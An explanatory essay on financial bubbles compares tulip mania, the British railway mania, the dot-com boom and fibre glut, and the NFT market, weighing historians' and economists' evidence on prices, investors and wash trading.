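The most expensive tulips had striped or feathered petals. A virus caused the patterns, but nobody knew that until the twentieth century. Growers could not predict which plain tulip would "break" into a pattern or whether the pattern would be beautiful. Seeds from a patterned flower produced plain ones, so a grower could preserve the pattern only through offsets, the small bulbs that form on the parent bulb. The virus also weakened the parent bulb, so it produced fewer offsets.

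Growers therefore could not quickly supply more of a beautiful new variety, however much buyers offered. They could eventually, because a bulb, unlike an NFT, makes copies of itself. If bulbs double in number every year, one becomes 16 after four years and 1,024 after ten. A sensible buyer expected the price of each bulb to fall but hoped to own many more. If an owner's stock grows by 50% a year while the price per bulb falls by 30%, its total value still rises by 5%.

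### Winter contracts

Growers dug up their bulbs in June and replanted them by about September. For the rest of the year they could sell only a promise of later delivery. Traders priced rare bulbs individually, often by weight in azen (one aas is about a twentieth of a gram), because a heavier bulb would produce more offsets. They sold common varieties by the pound or in lots of 1,000 azen, without naming a particular bulb.

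In the summer of 1636, tulip traders began meeting in taverns in groups they called colleges. UMass Dartmouth's *Tulipmania* (2016) reprints part of a satirical dialogue from 1637 in which a trader, Gaergoedt ("Greedy-goods"), explains the rules to a cautious friend, Waermondt ("True-mouth"). The buyer and seller each chose a man to represent them. The two men agreed on a price, which was written on both parties' slates. If both parties left the price on their slates, they had a deal. If only one rubbed it out, that party paid a small fine.

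Gaergoedt boasts of making more than 60,000 guilders in four months. When Waermondt asks whether he has received it all, Gaergoedt replies, "Oh no," but says he has letters from the buyers. For comparison, the historian Goldgar (2018) puts a master craftsman's yearly wage at around 300 guilders in *Tulip mania*.

Nobody had to put down a deposit. Often the seller had no bulb and the buyer had no money, and they expected to settle only the difference in price. If they had agreed on 500 guilders and the bulb was worth 600 at settlement, the seller would owe the buyer 100. People could therefore make bets far larger than they could afford to lose.

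Garber could not establish whether the ban on selling shares short also covered tulips. If it did, a pessimist had little to gain by selling bulbs he did not own, because a buyer who lost the bet could refuse to pay. Under those conditions, optimists would set the price, according to Miller's theory.

### Five weeks in 1637

New buyers from outside the trade arrived at the end of 1634, and prices rose quickly from the middle of 1635. Rare bulbs then doubled or perhaps tripled over a long period. Traders took up common bulbs only in November 1636, and those prices rose much faster. Garber converted the surviving prices to guilders for a bulb of 175 azen:

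| Variety | 2 January 1637 | 5 February 1637 | Rise | 1722 or 1739 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gheele Croonen | 0.41 | 20.5 | 50-fold | 0.025 |
| Switsers | 1 | 30 | 30-fold | 0.05 |
| Witte Croonen | 2.2 | 57 | 26-fold | 0.02 |
| Admirael de Man | 18 | 209 | 12-fold | 0.1 |
| Gheele ende Roote van Leyden | 17.5 | 136.5 | 8-fold | 0.1–0.2 |

Half a pound of Witte Croonen, a common bulb, cost 64 guilders in January and an average of 1,668 on 5 February. A master craftsman would have needed more than five years to earn the February price.

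Trouble began in Haarlem on 3 February, when a sale went badly, but the news took several days to reach other towns. On 5 February, buyers at an auction in Alkmaar, held for the orphans of a tulip owner, still promised some of the highest prices on record. Goldgar (2018), in *Tulipmania*, puts the total at 90,000 guilders, while Garber puts it at 68,553.

The next night, in an Amsterdam tavern, a cooper named Andries de Busscher sold a pound of Switsers to Joost van Cuyck for 1,100 guilders. Van Cuyck shook hands on it and paid for drinks. In the morning he objected to De Busscher's guarantor and said he needed to think. Goldgar reconstructs the quarrel from statements witnesses gave to notaries over the following days.

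The price is about 0.11 guilders per aas, which is also Garber's price for Switsers on 6 February, down from 0.17 the day before. The two figures may well come from the same sale. If so, one of the few prices from just after the peak comes from a buyer who agreed to it before he heard about the crash and then tried not to pay. Garber found no price for any common bulb between 9 February 1637 and 1642, when half a pound of Witte Croonen cost 37.5 guilders.

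### Three explanations of the prices

Garber argues that the famous prices for rare bulbs were normal, because a fashionable new variety always starts out expensive and becomes cheap as growers multiply it. An English Admiral bulb cost 700 guilders at the peak and 210 about six years later. That bulb and two other rare ones lost value at an average rate of 32% a year, compared with 28.5% for rare tulips in the eighteenth century, when Garber knew of no tulip craze (both rates are continuously compounded, equivalent to yearly falls of about 27% and 25%). Garber infers from this small difference that rare bulbs lost at most 16% of their value in the crash itself.

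Common bulbs don't fit this explanation. If Witte Croonen bulbs lost value at the normal rate after the crash, their 1642 price implies that half a pound was worth about 84 guilders in February 1637. The January price of 64 guilders was therefore reasonable, but the actual February price was about twenty times too high. Garber found no explanation in the supply of bulbs or the demand for flowers, and left open the possibility that those few weeks were a bubble.

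The argument about rare bulbs depends on very few prices, three from the 1630s and 1640s and four from the eighteenth century. It also assumes that the later prices were sensible. *Explaining the timing of tulipmania's boom and bust* (McClure and Thomas, 2017) recounts the economist Earl Thompson's objection that the later prices might just as well show that bulb markets are always prone to speculation. Garber also uses hyacinth prices for comparison, but some of them come from a period of hyacinth speculation in the 1730s, which strengthens Thompson's objection.

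Thompson (2007), in *The tulipmania*, offers a different reason to think there was no bubble. After the crash, tulip growers and dealers proposed that anyone who had bought since the end of November 1636 could cancel by paying 10% of the price. In May 1638 Haarlem let buyers cancel for 3.5%. Thompson argues that such changes turned ordinary contracts into options, which give the holder, for a fee, the right but not the obligation to buy at a fixed price.

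The fixed price in an option can be far above what anyone expects the bulb to be worth. Suppose a bulb has a 95% chance of being worth 200 guilders and a 5% chance of being worth 1,700, for an average of 275. A buyer would be foolish to commit to paying 1,000 for it. But a buyer who can cancel for 35 guilders would, on average, pay about 33 in cancellation fees and gain 35 from the rare success, so the contract is slightly profitable on average. The fixed price of 1,000 would then not be evidence that the buyer was irrational.

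The weak point of Thompson's argument is timing. It depends on traders having expected easy cancellation during the winter, but Haarlem set its 3.5% cancellation fee more than a year after the crash, and Garber reports that the authorities did not adopt the earlier 10% proposal. McClure and Thomas point to a 7,000-guilder sale in December 1636, in which a nervous buyer insisted on a written right to cancel for 10%. He would hardly have needed the clause if every contract already worked that way. Their other counterexample, the Alkmaar auction, is less convincing. They treat its high prices as cash payments, but the bulbs were in the ground, and Goldgar writes only of what the auction would have raised if the buyers had paid.

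McClure and Thomas propose that planting caused the boom by hiding how many bulbs there were. In their account, prices rose until shoots appeared in early February and revealed the glut. They calculate a 1.4% probability that the boom and the crash would both fall in the months their hypothesis predicts by chance. But the calculation treats every month as equally likely, although the trade was seasonal, and they knew the dates before they framed the hypothesis. They also imagine speculators in Haarlem looking out over fields of sprouts, whereas Garber cites a history of the trade according to which the city's growers kept their gardens inside the walls until the later eighteenth century. Fear of oversupply may still have played a part, and Goldgar thinks it probably did.

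### Who traded and who was ruined

The popular version comes from Charles Mackay's *Extraordinary Popular Delusions* of 1841. In a passage Roos quotes on the History channel's website, Mackay claimed that "even chimney-sweeps and old clothes-women" traded tulips. He also claimed that a sailor ate a valuable bulb by mistake and that the crash left the economy in distress. He used sales from 60, 130 and 200 years later to show how far prices had fallen.

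Mackay copied most of this from Johann Beckmann, a German historian of inventions. In *Tulipmania*, Goldgar traces Beckmann's account back through a botanist and a chronicler of the later seventeenth century to the satirical pamphlets of 1637. One pamphlet listed the oxen, pigs, wheat, beer and other goods that the price of a single Viceroy bulb could have bought, and later writers mistook the list for the actual payment. McClure and Thomas still cite it as a real exchange.

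Goldgar searched the archives for tulip traders and found about 285 in Haarlem, a city of 42,000, as well as 60 in Amsterdam and 25 in Enkhuizen. Most were merchants and master craftsmen, and many were relatives, neighbours or members of the same church. Only 37 people spent more than a few hundred guilders, and nearly all of them were wealthy. No bulb passed through more than five buyers. Goldgar could not trace any bankruptcy to tulips, and found tulip traders buying the houses of people who had gone bankrupt for other reasons.

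Most losses were on paper because no money was due until summer, when many buyers refused to collect their bulbs. A spice merchant in Alkmaar testified that none of his customers had paid. Goldgar therefore sees a crisis of trust among people who depended on one another's word, with little effect on the wider economy.

Doug French, who has written a book on early bubbles, replied in FEE's *Tulip Mania, Not a Myth* (2018) that bankruptcies in Amsterdam doubled between 1635 and 1637, and that Goldgar's own book describes years of lawsuits over tulips. Neither point weakens Goldgar's argument much. A citywide count does not show who went bankrupt or why, and plague had struck in the same years. The lawsuits show that buyers broke their promises, which Goldgar also says. French's point about the Witte Croonen price is stronger. Goldgar argues that paying a lot for something is not irrational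 if the next person may pay even more, but that is how a bubble works, and a few hundred prosperous people can have one without ruining anybody else.

French (2024) also argues that large increases in the money supply set off bubbles, and he estimates that deposits at the Bank of Amsterdam grew by 60% between 1633 and 1638. Kindleberger had left tulips out of his main study of manias because the tulip mania came before the spread of bank credit. Plentiful money may have helped cause it, but cannot explain why one kind of bulb became 26 times more expensive in five weeks.

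Goldgar's counts are minimums, since Amsterdam's court records are lost and the surviving bankruptcy records are patchy. Poor people who made small bets in taverns would have left little trace. The pamphlets are not a reliable substitute, because their writers wanted to mock the trade and had reason to exaggerate the number of traders and their losses. The pamphlets are more reliable on prices. In *Tulipmania*, a review of Goldgar's book, Price (2008) warns that many of the highest prices come from one pamphlet's account of an auction, but Garber found many of the pamphlet prices in a separate auction list too. Buyers only promised to pay these prices, though, and few did. Nobody recorded how many bulbs there were or what traders expected them to be worth in June, so their fundamental value in February 1637 can't be calculated.

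### What remained

Europeans kept buying more spices after the large profits had gone. The company that Dutch merchants formed to import them raised permanent capital by selling shares that anyone could resell, a method Victorian railway promoters later relied on.

The tulip trade survived its crash as well. In 1643 a dead dealer's bulbs sold for 42,013 guilders, and many of the people who had quarrelled in 1637 were still trading. In 2007 Goldgar put the Dutch share of international flower production at 70%, with tulips by far the most important flower. But the rare varieties did not keep their value. Semper Augustus, which had fetched thousands of guilders in 1637, was offered for a tenth of a guilder in a Haarlem catalogue of 1739 and has since disappeared from cultivation. Collectors still grow Gheele Croonen, which serious buyers in the 1630s looked down on as common.

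## Company accounts and share prices: railways and the dot-com boom

Railway and internet companies are easier to judge than tulip bulbs because they published their sales and dividends, and newspapers printed their share prices. Historians can estimate how much income buyers expected and then look up the actual amount.

### The railway mania

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first modern passenger line, opened in 1830, and by 1835 it was paying dividends of 9% to 10% a year. Its success set off a burst of railway promotion in the mid-1830s. Share prices fell back in 1837, but the new lines did well once they opened, and people who remembered the mania had learned from it that the sceptics were wrong. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) classes this first mania as wildly speculative but profitable for investors.

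Good harvests and low interest rates helped start a second, much larger boom in 1843. Every new line needed Parliament's approval, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Historians therefore know how much track promoters planned as well as how much they built. The figures below come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010).

| Year | Miles authorised | Miles open | Investment (£m) | Share of GDP | Revenue (£m) | Revenue per mile |
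|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 2,044 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 4.5 | £2,202 |
| 1844 | 805 | 2,148 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 5.0 | £2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,441 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 6.1 | £2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,036 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 7.5 | £2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 8.4 | £2,129 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 12.7 | £1,918 |

Parliament authorised about 9,400 miles of line from 1844 to 1847. The network grew by only about 5,300 miles between 1843 and 1852, so promoters must have dropped or postponed much of the authorised mileage. Even so, railway spending in 1847 came close to the national budget of about £50 million. Private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, provided nearly all the money for the railways.

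Railway share prices peaked long before spending on railways did. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) presents a share index that fell 66% over almost five years, from 1,984 on 8 August 1845 to 673 on 19 April 1850. Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland that cost £50 each when new, rose as high as £120, and were worth £20 at the end of 1849.

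New companies sold their shares in instalments, which made both gains and losses larger. A buyer might pay a £5 deposit on a £50 share and owe the other £45 later. If the value of the fully paid share rose 10% to £55, the buyer's £5 stake doubled to £10. If it fell 5% to £47.50, the stake halved to £2.50. Companies called for the rest of the money as they built, and *Deriving the railway mania* (Campbell, 2013) argues that these calls pushed prices down further.

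Railway dividends lagged share prices. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, reports that dividends on lines already running in 1843 rose from 4.4% of the shares' face value at the start of that year to 7.3% in July 1847. By the end of 1850 they had fallen to 2.9%. An investor who held shares in these lines from January 1843 to December 1850 and reinvested the dividends gained about 7% in total, while shares in large non-railway companies returned 57%.

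People kept using the trains. On the ten largest railways, third-class traffic nearly tripled between 1843 and 1846, helped by lower fares. Between 1847 and 1850, through a financial crisis and a recession, the ten companies' receipts from goods doubled and their total receipts rose by 44%. But their mileage rose by 110%, so receipts per mile fell by almost a third.

### The sums investors did not do

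Odlyzko argues that investors could have foreseen this using simple arithmetic and published figures. Enthusiasts expected a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1851. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) reports that promoters of new lines forecast revenue of about £2,000 a mile, and that many investors apparently hoped for £3,000. Either 30,000 miles at £2,000 or 20,000 miles at £3,000 comes to £60 million a year. British railways had taken in £6 million in 1845. Revenue of £60 million would have been more than a tenth of national income, and about as much as the government collected in taxes that people already found hard to bear. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

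Odlyzko inferred the £60 million figure, and investors did not have to believe it to buy shares. Each investor looked at the prospectus for a particular line, where the forecast could seem reasonable, and hardly anyone added up the forecasts.

Investors also misread the record of the 1830s. During the boom nearly everyone, sceptics included, repeated that traffic on the earlier lines had "exceeded the most sanguine expectations". They could have learned from published figures that revenue had not. Suppose promoters in the 1830s planned to build a line for £100, take £18.70 a year and spend a third of that on running it. The profit would be 12.5%, in the middle of the range they usually promised. In practice lines cost about twice the estimate to build and 42% of revenue to run. If revenue matched the forecast, the profit would be about £10.80 on £200, or 5.4%. Railway dividends around 1845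 did average about 5%, but they would have been nearer 11% if revenue had been double the forecast.

So the old revenue forecasts had been about right, and investors had no reason to treat the new ones as cautious. They probably did so because more passengers had turned up than expected. But those passengers made shorter journeys, and the long direct routes and rural branches that companies built in the 1840s depended on a kind of traveller who was fairly rare.

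The East Anglian Railway is an extreme case. Its promoters expected to spend £8,786 a mile and bring in annual revenue of £1,070 a mile. They spent £18,342 a mile, and in 1855 annual revenue was still only £687 a mile. That would have been a return of less than 4% even if the trains had cost nothing to run. If running costs still took 42% of revenue in 1850, the industry as a whole earned about 3% on the £246 million investors had put in, roughly what government bonds paid.

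Popular histories often blame the poor returns on fraud, especially by George Hudson, the "Railway King", who falsified accounts and stole from his shareholders. Odlyzko thinks the false accounts hid the poor returns for a while but did not cause them.

### Who bought railway shares, and at what price

Campbell judges the investors less harshly. Campbell compared railways with 22 large companies in other industries, such as banks, canals and docks, for each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. A share whose dividends are about to grow should cost more for each pound of its current dividend. On current dividends alone, railways looked overpriced in 80 weeks. After Campbell allowed for how dividends changed over the following two years, the overpricing disappeared, but when the allowance covered six years, railways looked overpriced in 41 weeks. Campbell concludes that investors foresaw the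 next couple of years well and priced railways sensibly on that basis, but missed the fall that came afterwards.

That is a generous use of the word "rational", since a railway share was a claim on decades of dividends. Campbell rightly replies that nobody could have predicted the potato blight of 1845 or the financial crisis of 1847. But Odlyzko has the better case on the extra track, because it was public knowledge from the day Parliament approved it, and Campbell's own tests link new track to falling dividends.

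Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, found little evidence in the mania's daily share prices for Pástor and Veronesi's theory that prices fall because a technology is succeeding and investors start to demand a higher return.

Campbell and Turner examined lists of railway subscribers that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846, and found that women and clergymen had promised just 1.2% of the money. Merchants had promised 30.7%, and the top 1% of subscribers had promised almost a third. Yet satirists of the time, and many historians since, described the buyers as widows, clergymen and other naive investors. Members of the committees that promoted new lines put in a lot of their own money and tended to pick railways that did worse than average in the long run, so insiders did not simply profit at everyone else's expense.

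The 1846 list, which covers the peak of the boom, names only people who had subscribed £2,000 or more, at a time when the Brontë household lived on about £200 a year. The lists also don't show who bought shares from the first subscribers, so Campbell and Turner examined the Great Western Railway, where women were more likely than men to have bought late and lost money, and merchants were more likely to have sold in time. Experienced people financed the mania, but the less experienced still seem to have done worse.

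### Internet shares and internet profits

The Nasdaq composite, an index of shares on the exchange where most US technology companies are listed, first closed above 1,000 in July 1995. It ended 1998 at 2,193 and 1999 at 4,069, and peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. It closed at 1,114 on 9 October 2002 and did not pass its old peak until April 2015.

Shares in pure internet companies moved much further. An index of them in Ofek and Richardson's *DotCom Mania* (2003) started at 100 at the end of 1997, reached 1,030 on 1 March 2000, and was down to 430 two months later.

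So many of these companies were losing money that Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, had to sort companies by price divided by sales instead of the usual price divided by profit. The paper cites an earlier estimate by Ofek and Richardson of the growth needed to justify internet companies' share prices. Even if these companies had already had the profit margins of established businesses, their profits would have had to grow by about 3,000% in ten years, or 41% a year, and shareholders would have had to accept no return in the meantime. A few companies do grow that fast, but here the average company in a group of several hundred would have had to do so.

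Pets.com sold pet food and toys over the internet. In its first months of business, through September 1999, it had $619,000 in sales and spent $11.8 million on advertising. It raised $82.5 million by selling shares in February 2000 and announced in November that it was closing.

### Why the sceptics did not stop it

Many professional investors thought these prices absurd. According to Miller's theory, prices would not reflect their opinion if they could not easily sell short, and Ofek and Richardson looked for signs that they couldn't. In February 2000, borrowing an internet share to sell it cost on average about one percentage point a year more than borrowing other shares. Options prices also suggested that short selling was difficult. An investor can copy the gains and losses of owning a share by buying one option and selling another. In 36% of the internet cases that Ofek and Richardson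 checked, the share cost more than the copy even after trading costs, compared with 24% for other companies. Anyone who could freely sell the share short would have done so, bought the copy and kept the difference.

An extra percentage point a year is not much to pay if you expect a crash, so the fee alone can't have kept many pessimists away. The risk that prices would double first probably deterred more of them.

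The evidence on lock-ups, the months after a listing when founders and employees cannot sell their shares, is stronger. Internet companies' shares lost 2% against other internet shares in the two days up to a lock-up's expiry and then kept falling, even though the date was public and an efficient market should have allowed for it in advance. Ofek and Richardson estimate that, before the crash, the end of a lock-up reduced a company's share price by about a third relative to the internet index.

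They think this also ended the boom. By the summer of 2000, lock-ups had expired on almost $300 billion of internet shares, and many of the new sellers knew the companies from the inside. The timing fits, but the evidence comes from only one crash, and the $300 billion figure is so large partly because share prices were so high.

None of this explains why some of the best-informed investors were buying. Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds for wealthy clients that can bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. Brunnermeier and Nagel examined the quarterly filings of 53 hedge fund managers. In March 2000 these managers held 31% of their share portfolios in expensive technology companies, compared with 21% for the market as a whole. The filings leave out short positions, which are bets on falling prices, but the funds' returns rose and fell with technology shares, so the managers had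 not secretly bet against them.

The experiences of two fund managers show why it was hard to refuse to buy technology shares. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management sold nearly all of its technology shares in 1999. Its clients saw other funds making more, and in the last three months of the year they withdrew about a quarter of the assets of one of its main funds. In March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked, Robertson announced that Tiger would close. George Soros's firm raised its technology holdings from under 20% of its share portfolio to about 60% in the third quarter of 1999, and new money came in. Soros's firm lost money and clients in the crash but survived.

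Hedge funds as a group tended to cut their holding of each company around the time its share price peaked, and their technology shares beat similar ones by about 4.5% a quarter. Some of that could be luck, since the data cover only twelve quarters. Still, the funds look more like investors who knew prices were too high and expected to sell to someone else, as in Harrison and Kreps's model, than like investors who had been fooled.

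### The fibre glut

Telecommunications companies repeated the railway investors' mistake in the late 1990s, with less excuse. WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest internet networks, claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the US Commerce Department cited the figure in 1998. Traffic had grown about that fast for a while in 1995 and 1996. But Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, then both researchers at AT&T, worked out from network data that it roughly doubled each year after that. They estimated that the main US networks carried 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997 and 20,000 to 35,000 three years later. This was about an eightfold increase, whereas doubling every 100 days would have produced a 2,000-fold one.

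In May 2000 a senior UUNET engineer, Mike O'Dell, was still predicting that traffic would grow a million-fold or more in five years. Starting from the lower figure for 2000, that would mean more than 200 million bits a second, day and night, for every person in the United States, at a time when a home modem ran at 56,000 bits a second.

Companies dug up roads and railway land to lay cable for this traffic, and Odlyzko puts the cost of the new long-distance networks in the United States at around $100 billion. Meanwhile, engineers were making each fibre carry far more. An optical fibre carries data as pulses of light, and several colours of light can share one fibre without interfering. In 1996 the equipment maker Ciena sold a system that sent 16 colours at 2.5 billion bits a second each, or 40 billion in all. By 2000 the best systems could send 160 colours at 10 billion each, or 1,600 billion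 in all. Capacity per fibre had grown 40-fold in four years, while traffic had grown perhaps 13- to 23-fold. A company that bought the new equipment could have carried all of its extra traffic on fewer fibres than it was already using.

By some estimates, operators were using less than 5% of the fibre in the United States in 2001. That figure overstates the waste, because most of the cost of laying fibre is in the digging, and a few hundred spare strands add little. But a dozen companies had dug along much the same routes, and the price of capacity collapsed. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debts. WorldCom followed in July, after admitting that it had reported billions of dollars of running costs as investment. Its bankruptcy was the largest in US history up to then.

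The cables still worked, and in December 2003 the Singaporean company ST Telemedia bought about 61% of Global Crossing for $250 million, free of most of the old debt. Because new owners had paid so little, they could charge low prices, and companies such as Google bought or leased unused fibre cheaply. YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming films in 2007. Both relied on moving huge amounts of data at prices too low to have covered the original cost of laying the cables.

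### Cisco and Amazon

Cisco, which makes the equipment that directs data around networks, was briefly the most valuable company in the world in March 2000. Its market value was more than 200 times its profit for that financial year, which was $2.7 billion.

The shares had lost almost 90% by October 2002. They closed above their old peak for the first time on 10 December 2025.

| Cisco | March 2000 | December 2025 |
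|---|---|---|
| Share price, adjusted for splits | $80.06 | $80.25 |
| Shares in issue | 6.9 billion | 3.95 billion |
| Value of the company | $555 billion | $317 billion |
| Sales in the financial year | $18.9 billion | $56.7 billion |
| Value divided by sales | 29 | 5.6 |

Sales tripled, and Cisco bought back so many shares that sales per share rose more than fivefold. That increase only offset the fall in what investors would pay for a dollar of sales. Cisco has paid dividends since 2011, but they didn't make up for inflation, since $80 in 2000 bought about as much as $150 did in 2025. People who bought the stock in March 2000 did badly even though they were right that the internet would need a great deal of Cisco's equipment.

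Amazon looked like a much worse company. It lost $720 million in 1999, on sales of $1.6 billion, and lost another $1.4 billion in 2000. Its shares fell 94%, from $106.69 at the close on 10 December 1999 to $5.97 on 28 September 2001, while sales nearly doubled over those two years. In 2002 the business brought in more cash than it spent, and in 2003 it made its first annual profit, of $35 million. The shares passed their 1999 high in October 2009, when annual sales were 15 times their 1999 level. At the end of 2025 the shares were worth about 43 times the 1999 high, adjusted for a later split. Someone who bought at that high and held through the 94% fall had made nearly 16% a year.

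Amazon was also lucky in its timing. It borrowed €690 million in February 2000, a few weeks before the market began to fall. If it had waited until the summer, it might have run out of money.

### What lasted

The railways and the surviving internet companies had customers who paid more than the service cost to run. Before the railways, coal could double in price within a dozen miles of the pit, so people would clearly pay to move it more cheaply. Pets.com, by contrast, sold many products for less than it paid for them, so gaining customers increased its losses.

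A business also has to keep going when investors stop sending money. In 1848 a pamphleteer named Arthur Smith claimed that railways made no profits and were paying dividends out of new shareholders' capital. If he had been right, the dividends would have stopped when the new capital did. But the main lines were still paying dividends, though smaller ones, in the early 1850s, when very little new capital was coming in. Amazon also managed to keep going without new money from investors in 2002, but most dot-com companies had proved unable to do so within a year or two of the crash.

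Falling costs are good for a technology but can hurt its owners. Better optical equipment made the internet cheap enough for video, but it also helped bankrupt the companies that had just laid the cable. Later companies could still use those cables, as they could the railway lines, whereas the money a failed online pet shop spent on advertising left them nothing to use.

These distinctions are much easier to draw afterwards, and the evidence comes mostly from companies that survived. In March 2000, a careful investor looking for paying customers and steady profits would have rejected Amazon and bought Cisco. Promoters planned more than a thousand railways in 1845, and few of the companies that got started were still independent by 1850. The Great Western was the only line for which Campbell and Turner could find shareholder lists from before, during and after the boom. Amazon's accounts are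 online, while those of the dot-coms that failed before listing their shares have mostly disappeared.

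## Transaction records and project audits: NFTs and blockchain

Public blockchains keep a permanent list of transactions, so anyone can still look up the sales of a failed NFT, whereas the accounts of most failed dot-coms are gone. Researchers can therefore study nearly the whole market instead of only its survivors. Companies mostly ran their own blockchain projects on private networks, so the best evidence about those projects comes from audits, court papers and shutdown announcements.

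### How a blockchain keeps a record

Computer files are easy to copy, which is a problem for digital money. If Ann has one digital coin, she could try to send it to both Ben and Carl. A bank prevents this by keeping the list of who has what and refusing the second payment. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, prevents it without putting anyone in charge of the list:

1. Ann writes a message that moves her coin to Ben and signs it with a secret key, which works like a password that she never has to show anyone.
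2. Computers on the network check the signature and check that Ann still has the coin. They gather valid payments into a batch, or block.
3. One computer wins the right to add the next block. On Bitcoin, computers compete by guessing the answer to a puzzle, which uses a lot of electricity. Ethereum, the main network for NFTs, has since September 2022 chosen at random among computers whose owners put down a deposit. Owners who cheat can lose it.
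4. Each block contains a short code calculated from the block before it. If somebody alters an old payment, the codes no longer match, and the other computers reject the altered list.

Once the network has accepted Ann's payment to Ben, a payment of the same coin to Carl fails the check in step 2.

A token is an entry on a blockchain that its holder can transfer. An NFT is a token that, unlike a bitcoin, is not interchangeable with others.

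The computers can agree on what the list contains, but they can't check whether a shipping container holds the coffee that somebody recorded, or whether the person who made a token for a picture also drew the picture. Having many computers check the list is also slower and more expensive than running one company's database, so it makes sense mainly when the people involved don't trust anyone to keep the list.

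### What the buyer of an NFT owns

An NFT usually consists of an identifying number and a link to a picture stored somewhere else. The buyer can sell the token or give it away. The buyer does not get the copyright to the picture unless the seller grants it separately, and can't stop other people from copying the picture. If the picture is on an ordinary website and the website closes, the token's link stops working.

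Anyone can make an NFT that links to somebody else's work, and the blockchain then records only who made the token. Nadini, Alessandretti and colleagues (2021) therefore overstate the case in *Mapping the NFT revolution* when they write that an NFT offers "indisputable answers" about who created an item.

### Six million sales

Nadini and colleagues collected 6.1 million sales of 4.7 million NFTs between June 2017 and April 2021. Until mid-2020, people spent about $60,000 a day on NFTs. By March 2021, they were spending more than $10 million a day. Christie's sold an NFT by the artist Beeple for $69.3 million that month.

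Most NFTs were cheap even then. Three-quarters had an average sale price below $15, and only 1% averaged more than $1,594. Only about a fifth sold a second time, so most had no resale price. The most active 10% of traders made 85% of the transactions.

In 2017, 66% of NFT resales were for less than the first sale price, compared with 27% in 2021. The 2021 figure leaves out owners who couldn't find a buyer, so it doesn't show that NFTs were a good investment.

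Recent sale prices of other NFTs in the same collection were the best predictor of an NFT's price, explaining more than half of the variation. The image's appearance alone explained at most 8%. We would expect this pattern if people were buying to resell, but it doesn't prove that they were, because recent nearby sales are also the best predictor of the price of a house someone buys to live in.

### Trading with oneself

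Public blockchains record addresses, which are strings of characters, instead of names. A person can create any number of addresses for free and "sell" a token from one to another at any price. This is called wash trading, and it looks like a real sale to everyone else.

Researchers look for circumstantial signs of wash trading, such as a token returning to an earlier owner after a few sales, or a buyer and seller whose first money came from the same address. These methods miss careful traders who fund each address separately, and they can wrongly flag friends who trade with each other.

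Estimates of NFT wash trading vary widely. In *NFT Wash Trading*, von Wachter, Jensen and colleagues (2022) examined trades up to mid-November 2021 in the 52 largest collections. Nearly all the collections contained suspicious trades, but these added at most $149.5 million to trading volume, in a market where volume reached $3.5 billion in September 2021 alone. The researchers call their estimate a lower bound, but still suspect that wash trading was rarer than industry observers believed.

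*A Game of NFTs* (2022) found 12,413 cases of wash trading worth $3.4 billion. All but $88 million of that was on one marketplace, LooksRare, where wash trading made up 85% of the volume. LooksRare opened in January 2022, after von Wachter and colleagues' data ended, and rewarded users with its own tokens according to how much they traded. Suppose someone sells an NFT to themselves for $1 million, pays a 2% fee of $20,000 and receives tokens worth $30,000. They make $10,000 without deceiving a buyer. These trades still made LooksRare's volume a very misleading measure of demand for NFTs.

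On OpenSea, then the largest marketplace, wash trading made up about 2% of volume between February 2021 and February 2023, according to *NFT Bubbles* (2023). The share was much higher on other marketplaces, so a figure for the whole market depends heavily on how much of the trading took place on marketplaces that paid people to trade.

### From the peak to 2026

The crash was severe, but news reports exaggerated it. Fortune (2022) reported that OpenSea handled a record $2.7 billion of sales on 1 May 2022 and only $9.34 million on 28 August, a fall of 99.7%. TechPowerUp's *NFT Craze Hits the Brakes as OpenSea Records 99% Volume Decline* gives $405.75 million for 1 May, which implies a fall of about 98%. The lower figure is more plausible, since $2.7 billion in a day would be most of what the whole market traded in its record month of 2021. Measuring from a record day also exaggerates the fall,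 and this one came straight after a heavily promoted sale of virtual land.

Longer periods give a fairer comparison. NFT trading came to nearly $2.8 billion in August 2021 and about $80 million a week two years later, according to Tom's Hardware's *NFT Hype Collapse Means 95% of The Digital Assets Are Now 'Worthless'*. That is a fall of about 87% in the monthly rate. Trading shrank again throughout 2025, and The Block's *2026 NFTs & Gaming Outlook* (2025) describes the remaining trading as concentrated in a few brands and reward schemes.

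Prices fell as far as volumes. Bored Apes, cartoon portraits that many celebrities bought, are the best-known collection. The lowest asking price for one was 153.7 ether (Ethereum's currency) at its 2022 high and 72.5 ether, or about $105,000, that August. In 2026 it was about 6.15 ether, or roughly $12,300, according to Value the Markets' *Justin Bieber's NFT Investment and the Evolving Landscape of Digital Collectibles*. Justin Bieber paid about $1.3 million for a Bored Ape in January 2022, and by 2026 the highest bid for it was 5.9 ether, less than $12,000.

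### The claim that 95% are worthless

In September 2023 many news outlets reported that 95% of NFTs had become worthless. Their source was dappGambl, which The Hindu identified as a crypto gambling site. The site had taken data on 73,257 NFT collections from another website and found that 69,795 of them, or 95%, had a market value of zero.

In *News flash*, an issue of a newsletter critical of the crypto industry, White argues that most of these collections had never been worth anything. Anyone can create an NFT, and most people who do never find a buyer. DappGambl did not check how many collections had been worthless during the boom, so its figure can't show a decline. It also concluded from its count of collections that 95% of holders, or 23 million people, had worthless investments, but a collection that nobody bought has no holders to lose money.

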